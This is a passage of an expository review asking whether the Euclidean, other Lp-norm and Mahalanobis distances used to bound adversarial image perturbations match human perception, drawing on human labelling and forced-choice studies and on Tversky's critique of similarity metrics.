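# Do Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances match human perception of adversarial changes?

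## Adversarial perturbations and the distances used to limit them

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a machine-learning model's input intended to make the model give a wrong answer. Most of the research concerns photographs. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a neural network give a photograph a different label by changing the photograph too slightly for a person to see. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits Battista Biggio and colleagues with an independent discovery in the same year and traces attacks on spam filters back to 2004. In a typical demonstration from the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), a network correctly labels a photograph of a robin with 98.23% confidence, then gives a wrong label after a change of at most 4/255 of the brightness range in any pixel.

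Researchers usually judge whether a change is small by computing a distance between the lists of pixel values before and after it. They adopted this practice early and compared it with human judgement only later.

### The three conditions

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, write the definition as three conditions. Let x be the original input, c its correct label, F(x) the label that the model gives, x′ the altered input, D a distance, and ε (epsilon) a number that the researcher fixes beforehand. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

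- F(x) = c: the model labels the original correctly;
- F(x′) ≠ c: the model gives the altered version some other label;
- D(x, x′) ≤ ε: the altered version lies no farther than ε from the original.

The number ε is the attacker's budget.

Without the distance condition, replacing a photograph of a cat with one of a dog would count as a successful attack. The model would correctly answer "dog", but this would be counted as an error because it differs from the original label c. The definition includes no test of whether the altered picture still shows a cat. It keeps the label c on the assumption that a person would still apply it to any picture within a distance of ε from the original.

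In security research, the limit also stands in for a human guard who might notice the attack. Sharif and colleagues give the example of a person who wears a disguise at an airport. If staff recognise the disguise, they can detain the wearer, whatever label the software gives. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, call this guard the "inspector", who looks at each item before it reaches the classifier and picks out the suspicious ones. Because D is measured from the original to the altered version, using D as the limit in effect assumes that the inspector knows what the original looked like, though Sen and colleagues concede that a real inspector may never have seen it.

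Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, doubt that this game resembles real security problems. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a copyright filter, but the viewers want the attacker to succeed and will tolerate cropping or a larger background. NIST reports a case consistent with this doubt, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing a minimal change. This weakens the story about the inspector, but the distance condition is still needed, because nobody can call the model's new answer a mistake without some assurance that the right answer has stayed the same.

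### The p-norms

A computer stores a grey image as one number per pixel and a colour image as three, for red, green and blue. Subtract the original from the altered version, number by number, and the result is a list of changes v = (v₁, …, vₙ). The p-norms are a family of formulas that turn this list into a single size:

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

For example, an attacker might brighten the first pixel of a four-pixel greyscale image by 3 and darken the third by 4, where brightness runs from 0 to 255. The change is (3, 0, −4, 0). The table compares it with a change of 5 to a single pixel.

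| Norm | What it measures | (3, 0, −4, 0) | (5, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-norm | number of values changed | 2 | 1 |
| 1-norm | sum of the absolute changes | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5 |
| 2-norm (Euclidean) | square root of the summed squares | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 5 |
| ∞-norm | largest single change | 4 | 5 |

The formula is undefined at p = 0, so the 0-norm is defined by convention as the number of changed values. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead count changed pixels, so a colour pixel counts once however many of its three values change. As p grows, the formula approaches the ∞-norm because the largest term dominates the others.

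The two changes are equally large in Euclidean distance. The single-pixel change is larger in the ∞-norm but smaller in the 0-norm and the 1-norm, so which change counts as smaller depends on the choice of p. None of these four sizes depends on where in the image the changes occur, so a change of three units counts the same on a face as on a patch of grass.

The choice of p also affects what attackers produce. In the fast gradient sign method, an early attack, the attacker finds whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's error, then moves the value by ε in that direction. This changes the whole image faintly and uses the full ∞-norm budget. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains why this works. If a model relies on many weak features, such a change can shift all of them the wrong way at once. Projected gradient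 descent, a stronger attack, repeats smaller steps and pulls the image back inside the budget after each. A 0-norm budget lets an attacker change a handful of pixels by as much as the brightness scale permits. Szegedy and colleagues had set no fixed budget and searched for the smallest change, in Euclidean distance, that would produce a label of their choosing.

### How the norms became standard

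Szegedy and colleagues used Euclidean distance. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues later argued for the ∞-norm, and Nicolas Papernot and colleagues for the 0-norm. Carlini and Wagner then built a stronger attack for each of the three. They said they chose these distances because most existing work had used one of them. They also wrote that no distance is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity, and left the search for a good one to future work. Ten years later, *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) cites Carlini and Wagner for the statement that researchers commonly use these three norms.

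Sen and colleagues looked at how authors justified the habit. Of 32 papers that they surveyed, 27 used pixel norms in attacks. Half of those 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification. The sample is small, and it bears on reasons only: a measure that people adopt out of habit might still turn out to fit. (Sen and colleagues went on to test the fit, and their participants' judgements did not bear it out.)

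There are better arguments for norms than precedent. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that human perception is hard to measure, and that alternatives such as structural similarity, an image-quality score, are computationally demanding and pose problems for calculating gradients. *From Approximation to Emergence* acknowledges that the usual norms are imperfect models of perception but defends them because each makes the threat mathematically explicit. That is very useful for proving that a model withstands every attack within a perturbation budget, or for comparing two defences on equal terms. It has no bearing on what people see, however, and *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still calls the relation between these norms and human perception "not straightforward".

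The budgets have become conventions too. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of attack-resistant models, has four tracks, across which Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counts 186 models:

| Images | Norm | Budget | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs, ten categories) | ∞ | 8/255 | 98 |
| CIFAR-100 (the same format, a hundred categories) | ∞ | 8/255 | 38 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | ∞ | 4/255 | 30 |
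| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 0.5 | 20 |

The 8/255 limit and the Euclidean limit of 0.5 allow very different sets of pictures. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so an attacker under the first limit can change every value by about 3% of its range. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the Euclidean limit. But an attacker under the Euclidean limit can change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times as much as 8/255.

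*How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses 1-norm budgets of 2 and 4 on the CIFAR datasets and 10 and 20 on ImageNet to attack ordinary models. For attack-resistant models, it uses ranges in which the attack neither always succeeds nor always fails, so these ranges are based on attack success rather than visibility. Other papers consider visibility. *SORA* (2026) follows earlier work in using 8/255 but goes down to 3/255 for greyscale images of tissue, to keep the change imperceptible and avoid altering the true label. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes its changes at 8/255 as small but "not strictly imperceptible", since a minority of them are visible on close inspection.

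### Letting some directions count for more

Every p-norm gives all pixel values the same weight. A distance can instead weight some directions of change more than others, and those weights can come from the data. The variance of a quantity is its average squared deviation from its mean, so a quantity that spreads widely has a large variance. The covariance of two quantities is positive if they tend to be high or low together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. A covariance matrix is a table of the variance of every feature and the covariance of every pair of features.

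Each photograph in a large collection of sky photographs can be plotted as a dot using the same two neighbouring pixels, with the left pixel's brightness on the horizontal axis and the right pixel's on the vertical. Neighbouring bits of sky are almost equally bright, so the dots form a long, narrow band along the diagonal. Brightening both pixels of one photograph by 10 moves its dot along the band, to a place among other photographs. Brightening the left pixel by 10 and darkening the right one by 10 moves the dot sideways out of the band, to a region with hardly any photographs.

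The Euclidean distance is √200, about 14.1, for both changes. Suppose the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 40 along the cigar and 5 across it. Then brightening both pixels moves the image about a third of a standard deviation, while brightening one and darkening the other moves it nearly three. The Mahalanobis distance measures distance in standard deviations in this way.

Such weights describe how photographs vary, which may differ from how people see them. Human vision also weights changes unequally. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis, notes that people notice changes more readily on flat areas than on textured ones, and are more sensitive to shifts in red and green than in blue. Researchers can also estimate the weights directly from observers, without using the covariance of the data.

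### How researchers test people

The just-noticeable difference is the smallest change along a given direction that an observer reports seeing. To measure it, Sen and colleagues had participants start from an untouched photograph and press an arrow key to strengthen one change step by step. Participants could go back at any time, and they submitted the picture when the change became just noticeable. If a distance fits perception, all the just-noticeable versions of a photograph should be equally far from the original according to that distance. As a check, the researchers mixed in four trials in which the picture abruptly became noisy at step 20, and they excluded the 26 of 68 participants who stopped too far from that step at least once. Even with such checks, participants decide for themselves how sure to be before they submit, so a cautious person ends up with a higher threshold.

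A forced-choice test deals with participants' caution by not letting them wait. Each participant sees two pictures, one of them altered, and has to say which. Someone who sees no difference must still answer, and will be right about half the time by chance. "Imperceptible" then has a testable meaning, which is that people do no better than chance. Establishing this takes many trials. Over 50 trials, someone who is purely guessing will get between 18 and 32 right more than 95% of the time, so 30 correct answers are only weak evidence that a participant can see the change.

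Other studies show one picture at a time and ask whether it is altered, so the results again depend on how cautious participants are about answering "altered". *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tested 330 people, each of whom saw 50 images made up of ten pictures in five versions, one untouched and the others altered at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. A participant who always answered "altered" would have been right 80% of the time. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) used 25 altered and 25 untouched images, and participants flagged 42% of the altered ones at a budget of 16/255. Interpreting that result requires knowing how many untouched images they also flagged, since a rate of 42% would mean they could not see the change, while 5% would mean they often could.

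Sharif and colleagues tested similarity by having separate groups of people label images. One group labelled untouched images, another labelled images with changes meant to fool only a network, and a third labelled images with changes meant to fool people too. They did not ask participants whether two pictures looked alike, reasoning that pictures can be alike in many ways. No participant labelled two versions of the same picture, so none could carry over an answer from the original. Across three studies, 399 participants each categorised 25 images by picking one of ten labels, so chance accuracy was 10%. Because the images were thumbnails, participants saw them at the original size and at two and four times that size. If the groups disagree about what a picture shows, its two versions definitely look different to people, but agreement means only that the versions are likely to be similar.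 For example, a participant who sees a 7 covered in grey specks will answer "7", so the data won't show whether they noticed the specks.

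## Unnoticed, same label, same meaning: what a change can preserve

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues altered handwritten digits to fool a network. People could still read the digits, so the researchers concluded that people could not perceive the changes. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, point out that the attack changed up to 14% of an image's pixels and often covered important parts of the image, so people may well have seen the changes and read the digits anyway.

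### Four properties

A change is indistinguishable if people who see the original and changed versions side by side cannot tell which is which. In a well-known extreme case, a network took a changed photograph of a panda for a gibbon. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that the change to each pixel was smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, which is too small for a standard 8-bit image file to store.

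An altered picture is inconspicuous if people who see it alone do not suspect that anyone has changed it. An inspector who has never seen the original can check only for this. If someone recolors a blue car green in a photograph, the result is inconspicuous, although anybody who sees both versions will notice the difference. Conversely, some untouched photographs look doctored because of odd lighting or compression marks, and they still look doctored after someone adds invisible noise.

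An inconspicuous change may still alter the label, as when an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with an ordinary photograph of a dog. To say exactly what it means to keep the label, let P(y | x) be the share of people who give picture x the label y. A change from x to x′ is label-preserving if

argmax_y P(y | x) = argmax_y P(y | x′)

where argmax picks out the label with the largest share. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing attacks on people, state the condition in this form. It is a coarse condition. Suppose that 96 of 100 people read the original digit as a 7 and four read it as a 1, and that after the change 55 read a 7 and 45 a 1. The most frequent label is still 7, so the change counts as label-preserving even though it has misled a large minority.

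A change can also preserve a picture's label but alter its meaning. If a model sorts road signs by type, a sign altered from 45 to 75 is still a "speed limit sign", but it now allows drivers to go much faster. If the model had a separate label for each limit, the correct label would change too. Whether a change preserves the label therefore depends partly on which labels the model uses.

### Four tests of a distance

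The claim that a distance "tracks perception" can also mean several things. As an invented example, suppose people notice grain in a photograph of clear sky when the altered version is more than 3 units from the original, but in a photograph of grass only when it is more than 12 units away. In both photographs, adding grain always increases the distance and makes the change more visible. The table applies four tests to this distance.

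| Test | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Every version that looks unchanged lies within the budget ε | Passes at ε = 12, fails at ε = 3 |
| Sufficiency | Every version within the budget looks unchanged | Passes at ε = 3, fails at ε = 12 |
| Equal visibility | All just-noticeable changes lie equally far from their originals | Fails: 3 for sky, 12 for grass |
| Ranking | The more visible of two changes is always the larger | Passes within each photograph, fails between them |

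Almost any distance will pass the sufficiency test if the budget ε is small enough, and the necessity test if ε is large enough, but passing both at the same ε is much harder. Here no budget passes both. At ε = 3 the limit excludes a lot of grain that nobody would see on grass, and at ε = 12 it allows grain that everyone would see on sky.

A distance can also pass the equal-visibility test but rank changes poorly. For example, people might start to notice both grain and blur at a distance of 5, but find grain at 10 glaring and blur at 12 still mild. A budget of 5 would then work well for hiding changes, but the distance would be a poor guide to how bad stronger changes look. Nor can a researcher set the budget from good ranking alone, because squaring every distance would change the threshold without changing the order.

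Each test can be applied to any of the four properties, but a result for one property may not hold for another. The labelling studies by Sharif and colleagues address necessity and sufficiency for labels, and the arrow-key procedure used by Sen and colleagues addresses equal visibility for noticing.

### Influence without recognition

A change may affect which labels people choose without changing the most frequent one. Elsayed and colleagues looked for such effects by giving people very little time to classify each picture. They think it is a mistake to define adversarial examples as imperceptible, because a change that makes a person misclassify a picture has altered what that person perceives. Under that definition, adversarial examples for people could not exist. The researchers counted a label as correct if it matched the one people give the unaltered picture.

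Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for 63 milliseconds each (71 in some sessions), followed by ten flashes of high-contrast noise. Participants pressed one of two buttons, for example "cat" or "dog". The changes to the pictures were designed to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitates how human sight blurs away from the centre of gaze. The limit on the changes was 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, four times the usual 8. People could see changes of this size, but with unlimited time they generally still gave the original label.

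For comparison, the researchers turned each change upside down before adding it to the picture. This keeps its size in every p-norm, but the change no longer lines up with the picture. Two networks not used to build the attack changed their answers on fewer than 1.5% of these control pictures. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher on the adversarial pictures than on the controls (95% confidence interval). In another condition, neither available answer was correct. For example, a participant might see an aeroplane, altered at a budget of 40 to resemble a dog, and have to answer "cat" or "dog". People chose the attacker's target more than half the time in all three pairs of categories tested, which would not happen if the changes merely spoiled the pictures.

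Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, reanalysed these data and questioned them. With no time limit, 50 new participants still made errors on 13.5% of the adversarial images of cats and dogs, compared with 8.9% of the controls. Changes this large may have worked partly by hiding details that people need to recognise the animals.

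Their own experiments used smaller changes, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the same scale, and set no time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph, such as a picture of an omelette, side by side and answered a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Both versions showed the same thing, so participants could not use the photograph's obvious content to choose between them.

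| The two versions | Participants | Choices in the predicted direction, above 50% | Cohen's d at budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like or less cat-like to networks | 389 | 3 to 5 points | 0.18 |
| Another object altered towards "cat", or with the same change mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points | 0.20 |
| Another object altered towards "cat" or towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points | 0.18 |

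Cats are one example of the categories used, which also included dogs, birds and bottles. The ranges in points are 95% confidence intervals over all four budgets. Cohen's d is the average departure from chance divided by the standard deviation between participants, and values near 0.2 are considered small. At a budget of 2, people in the third experiment chose as predicted on 52% of trials, while a network that the attack had not used did so on 85.3%.

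Each participant completed 96 real trials, or 24 per budget if they were split evenly over the four budgets. Over 24 trials, the score of someone who only guesses would vary by about ten percentage points from one run to the next, so detecting a two-point effect took hundreds of people. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed single pictures and asked directly what they were, participants made relatively few errors even at a budget of 16, so the changes that shifted people's choices mostly didn't alter the labels they gave.

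Each experiment has a weakness. A cat can look more cat-like simply because the change has sharpened it. In the mirrored comparison, the adversarial version also looked more distorted than its control, although a follow-up indicated that participants were not choosing on that basis. The third experiment is the most convincing because participants gave different answers about the same pair of pictures when the question changed from "cat" to "truck", which sharpness or general distortion can't explain. But asking which omelette looks more like a cat is strange, and people may interpret the question in different ways.

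People chose as predicted more than half the time, so they must have been able to tell the two versions apart at least occasionally. This doesn't show that they could tell a photograph changed by 2 levels from the original, because both versions had been altered and could differ from each other by up to 4 levels in any pixel value.

In the mirrored comparison, both versions have the same size in every p-norm, yet one looked more distorted than the other, so the p-norms fail the ranking test on these pairs. A Mahalanobis distance computed from a collection of photographs would probably fail too. It also depends only on the change, not on the picture underneath, and mirroring would hardly affect its value if the objects in the collection face left about as often as right.

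Changes at the same budget can also differ in how strongly they influence people's judgments. In a further experiment, 396 participants compared changes computed from convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small local filters, with changes computed from self-attention networks, which relate distant parts of a picture to one another. Both kinds of change had a budget of 16. Participants picked the self-attention version as the better match for the target category in about 60 to 63% of trials. The self-attention changes tended to follow the edges of objects in the photograph.

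### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone asked whether people can work out a network's wrong answer if they try. They told participants about a machine that sometimes "gives surprising answers", showed them pictures that had produced such answers, and asked them to guess the machine's answer. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", patterns that researchers had generated from scratch until a network confidently labelled them as familiar objects. A fooling image has no original, so no distance or budget applies to it. Other pictures were altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with altered surfaces.

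Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often the average participant agreed with it.

| Pictures and choices | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
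| Fooling images: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling images: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling images: 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns like television static: eight images | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits: nine other digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy corner: two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Rendered objects: two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

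The two measures diverge most in the experiment with 48 images and 48 labels. Random guessing yields one match on average. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted participants with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that if everyone guessed at random, about 26% would get two or more matches and 37% exactly one, so about 45% would count as agreeing. The actual figure was 88%, so people were not just guessing, but they matched the machine on only about five of the 48 images. None of the 335 people who took part in the two versions of this experiment matched it on half of the images.

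Some images accounted for much of the agreement. One that the network labelled "chainlink fence" does look like a chainlink fence, but on 21 of the 48 images people agreed with the network no more often than expected by chance. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that participants were using simple cues such as colour to rule out unlikely labels. They tested this on ten of the images with 200 new participants, who chose among four labels. With random alternatives, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time. The researchers then picked alternatives that shared some visible feature with the image. For an orange curve that the network called a volcano, for example, they offered a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance.

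The researchers hand-picked the alternatives to be difficult, so the lower figure is not a fairer estimate of how far people and networks agree. The comparison does show that people had seen something in the image that fits both a volcano and a table lamp. With every label available, the network had classified the image as a volcano with more than 99% confidence. Dujmović and colleagues also generated their own static-like images, and people did no better than chance on any single image, so Zhou and Firestone's result for static depends on which static images people see.

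People can guess the machine's label without changing their own. In the digit experiment, participants had to say which digit the machine had seen instead of the real one. A person who correctly guesses that it read a 4 as a 7 still sees a 4. Zhou and Firestone think it unlikely that people truly recognised most of the objects, and compare the images to a cloud that looks like a dog without looking as if it is a dog. One version of their 48-label experiment left out the machine and just asked "What is this?" The results were nearly the same, but people still had to pick from the list. Zhou and Firestone also doubt that anyone could find a gibbon in the panda photograph, even in a forced choice. Their results therefore concern patterns and changes that people can plainly see, and don't settle what happens at small budgets, where the best evidence comes from Veerabadran and colleagues.

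### Tversky's objection

A more general doubt is whether any distance could match human judgements of similarity. In mathematics, a distance D has to obey three rules for all objects a, b and c:

- minimality: D(a, b) ≥ D(a, a) = 0;
- symmetry: D(a, b) = D(b, a);
- the triangle inequality: D(a, b) + D(b, c) ≥ D(a, c).

The Mahalanobis distance and the distances based on the four commonly used norms obey all three. In *Features of Similarity*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1977) argued that human judgements of similarity need not obey any of them. People recognise some pairs of identical things as "the same" more readily than others, which casts doubt on minimality. Tversky challenged the triangle inequality with an example based on William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar.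 He admitted that such examples do not strictly refute the inequality.

His main evidence was against symmetry. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" and three preferred the reverse. Two further groups of 77 rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with the order within each pair reversed for the second group. On average, ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first.

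Tversky explained this by treating objects as sets of features. If A and B are the features of a and b, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here f measures how prominent a set of features is, A ∩ B contains the features that the two objects share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The weights θ, α and β depend on the task. People who judge how similar a is to b focus on a, so α is larger than β. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shared features of the two countries count for 10, China's own for 8 and North Korea's own for 2, with θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. Then the similarity of North Korea to China is 10 − 1.6 − 1.6 = 6.8, and the similarity of China to North Korea is 10 − 6.4 − 0.4 = 3.2.

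A later reply, *similar and similar concepts*, attributes the effect to grammar. In five experiments, people showed the same asymmetry for 20 expressions that seem symmetrical, even "equal" and "identical". If "x is identical to y" and "y is identical to x" seem different to people, word order is a more likely cause than the concept of similarity. This considerably weakens the example of the countries.

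It does not apply to another of Tversky's experiments, in which participants had no such sentences to judge. He and Yoav Cohen briefly showed 32 people two letters, one after the other. Participants knew one of the letters in advance and reported whether the two were the same. They wrongly answered "same" in 17.1% of trials when the known letter contained the other, as E contains F, and in 12.4% when the other letter contained the known one. If this carries over to altered images, people who know the original would overlook the removal of a stroke more often than the addition of the same stroke. Every p-norm and every Mahalanobis distance with a fixed matrix gives the removal and the addition the same size.

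Tversky accepted that symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in many others. Two versions of one photograph usually differ much less in prominence than two countries do, so the error from assuming symmetry may well be small for faint changes. A symmetric distance can still pass the sufficiency test if its budget is small enough that people miss changes in both directions, but it cannot rank changes perfectly if people find a change easier to see than its reverse.

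## Euclidean distance and human labels

Like the other p-norms, Euclidean distance does not depend on where in an image the changes fall, whether they are next to each other, or what the image shows. These all affect how a person labels the image, so a small change in Euclidean distance may alter the label while a large one may leave it the same.

### Haze, specks and a missing bird

A colour photograph of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values, here running from 0 to 1. If an attacker changes every value by 8/255, the distance is

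8/255 × √268,203 ≈ 16.2

and the picture acquires a faint haze. Another attacker might turn a few black pixels white. Each of these pixels has three values that change by 1, so k of them give a distance of √(3k), which reaches 16.2 when k is 88. That is one pixel in a thousand, or a patch roughly 9 by 9 if they lie together.

Euclidean distance squares each change, so large changes to a few pixels can count as much as small changes to the whole picture. Changing one value across the full range adds as much to the sum as changing 1,016 values by 8/255. The distance also doesn't depend on where the changes are, so 88 white pixels scattered over a night sky are as far from the original as a patch of 88 white pixels in one corner.

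The original content of the changed pixels can matter even more. Suppose the 88 black pixels are the silhouette of a distant bird against a white sky. Turning them white leaves an empty sky, whereas the bird stays clearly visible through the haze, which has the same Euclidean length.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give two examples with real photographs. They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at a Euclidean distance of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry at 22. Random noise at the same distances left the goldfinch and the crab easy to recognise. They did not test these examples on participants, but they point out that the same problem will arise in any collection of photographs with small objects, because a change of small Euclidean distance is enough to cover a small object. Borji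 (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, adds that people depend more on some pixels, such as those that form edges, than on others, and that no p-norm accounts for this.

### Long distances that keep the label

Moving the bird to a clear part of the sky produces a larger Euclidean distance than deleting it. The move turns 88 pixels from black to white and another 88 from white to black, which gives a distance of √(3 × 176), or about 23. Any distance limit that lets an attacker make this move therefore also lets them delete the bird.

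Small shifts and rotations have the same effect on real photographs, because they change the values along every edge. Sharif and colleagues reproduce two 32 × 32 pictures that earlier researchers had shifted and rotated slightly, causing a network to mistake a dog for a cat and a horse for a truck. The Euclidean distances were at least 15.83, out of a possible 55.43. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, and at least one had changed by 0.87 of the full range. The public leaderboard for attack-resistant models limits the Euclidean distance for pictures of this format to 0.5, about a thirtieth of 15.83. Sharif and colleagues did not ask participants to label these two pictures, but most people would still recognize a slightly tilted horse.

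Sharif and colleagues note that the best defences against norm-limited attacks failed against shifts and rotations, which exceed the limit those defences were built for.

People can also recognise images despite much more visible changes. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid a coloured geometric pattern over photographs from ten visually distinct categories. Six people labelled 25 pictures at each of four opacities (0, 64, 96 and 128 out of 255), with no time limit. Their average accuracy was above 93% at every opacity. At the highest opacity, the best of the five networks tested on this task mislabelled about 13% of the pictures.

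Zimmerli and colleagues did not limit the size of the change, but a rough estimate shows how large it could be. At opacity 128, a covered pixel moves about halfway to the colour of the pattern. If the pattern covered a quarter of a 224 × 224 picture, and every value underneath differed from the pattern by 0.5, the Euclidean distance would be about 48. Changing every value in the same picture by 8/255 gives a distance of about 12. Six people is a very small sample, and ten distinct categories make the task easy, but precise measurement isn't needed to see that people kept the same label through changes larger than any customary budget allows.

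### What a larger budget lets in

A researcher could raise the budget until it includes these changes, and a recent pilot study gives some idea of what else it would then include. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) reverses the usual attack by searching for changes of at least a given Euclidean length that leave the network's answer correct, however hard the picture becomes for people to recognize. The pictures come from CIFAR-10 and are 32 × 32 pixels, like the tilted horse.

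Most of Borji's evidence about recognisability comes from stand-ins for people, such as a second, separately trained network. Borji also supplied a protocol for a full human study and tried it on five people, who gave 260 judgements. They chose from the list of categories or answered "cannot tell". As a control, some pictures had random noise of the same Euclidean length in place of the attack's changes. The table gives the share of pictures labelled correctly, which was 100% for the network under attack.

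| Distance | People, attack | Second network, attack | People, random noise | Second network, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 93% | 85% | 93% |
| 2.5 | 88% | 96.5% | 81% | 54% |
| 5 | 63% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 8 | 37% | 64% | 44% | 15% |
| 16 | 8% | 48.5% | 5% | 14.5% |

At a distance of 16, about the same as for the shifted and rotated pictures, people recognised almost none of the attacked pictures and answered "cannot tell" on 83% of them. A distance limit large enough to include the tilted horse would therefore also allow attacked pictures that people can rarely recognise.

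Apart from the untouched baseline, the pilot has only 12 to 23 judgements of the attacked pictures at each distance. At a distance of 5, the 95% confidence interval is 42% to 84%, which is too wide to show whether the attack or random noise of equal length does more harm. The fall from 88% to 8% is too large to be chance, but five people are too few to show exactly where it happens. The second network's scores should not count as evidence about people. At a distance of 5 it read 20% of the noisy pictures when people read half of them, and at 16 it read nearly half of the attacked pictures when people read hardly any.

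### Short distances that change the label

Early evidence on whether people still give an image the same label after a small adversarial change came from MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 grayscale images of handwritten digits. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) raised pixels to full brightness, two at a time, until a network classified the image as a digit they had chosen. Successful attacks changed about 32 of the 784 pixels on average. The researchers then showed digits to 349 people online and asked whether each picture was a digit and, if so, which one.

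People read 95.3% of the untouched digits correctly. They read 90% correctly when the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% when it had changed more. For this one kind of change, larger changes led to more misreadings, as a norm would predict. Papernot and colleagues thought that darkened pixels were harder to notice than brightened ones, but at full strength people read almost the same share correctly, 90.5% of the darkened digits and 90% of the brightened ones.

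Sharif and colleagues studied image changes chosen to mislead people. Of the 399 people in their labelling studies, 201 saw digits and two groups of 99 saw CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Norm and pictures | Size of change | Untouched | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-norm, digits | 4 to 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| Euclidean, photographs | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
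| ∞-norm, photographs | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the digits, Sharif and colleagues used Papernot's attack to fool the network, which changed 4.90% of the pixels on average. One member of the team then edited the same 75 digits by hand in a photo editor, trying to make both people and the network misread them while changing as few pixels as possible. These edits changed 4.48% of the pixels. A majority of participants misread each of the 75 edited digits. Their average confidence was 4.19 out of 5, so they had probably seen a different digit rather than guessed at an illegible one.

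The number of changed pixels also limits the Euclidean distance. No pixel value can change by more than 1, so altering about 35 pixels gives a distance of at most √35, or 5.9, and altering 38 gives at most 6.2. Specks and pen strokes with similar Euclidean distances had opposite effects on the label.

Sharif and colleagues tested Euclidean distance directly by running the same kind of attack twice on each of 100 photographs, rescaling the change to a length of exactly 6 after every step. One run started from a version with high structural similarity to the original and the other from a version with low structural similarity, both 6 units away. People labelled 89% of the first set correctly and 57% of the second. The 89% did not differ significantly from the 93% for untouched photographs, so whether people could still label a photograph correctly after a change of length 6 depended on the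 direction of the change.

Confidence was 2.97 in the second set, compared with 4.37 in the first. This suggests a different kind of failure from the edited digits. Many of these photographs had probably become hard to recognize without starting to look like something else.

For the ∞-norm, the researchers likewise steered the attack towards high or low structural similarity. Even the changes they had tried to hide significantly lowered accuracy, from 91% to 79%.

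### Were the budgets too large?

One objection to these results is that a person edited the digits by hand, although an algorithm altered the photographs. If staying within a distance budget is supposed to guarantee that people would give an image the same label, a single counterexample refutes the guarantee, even one made by hand. The hand edits are not evidence that ordinary attacks change what people read, and Sharif and colleagues say explicitly that they do not mean this. Their participants correctly read 97% of the digits from the ordinary attack.

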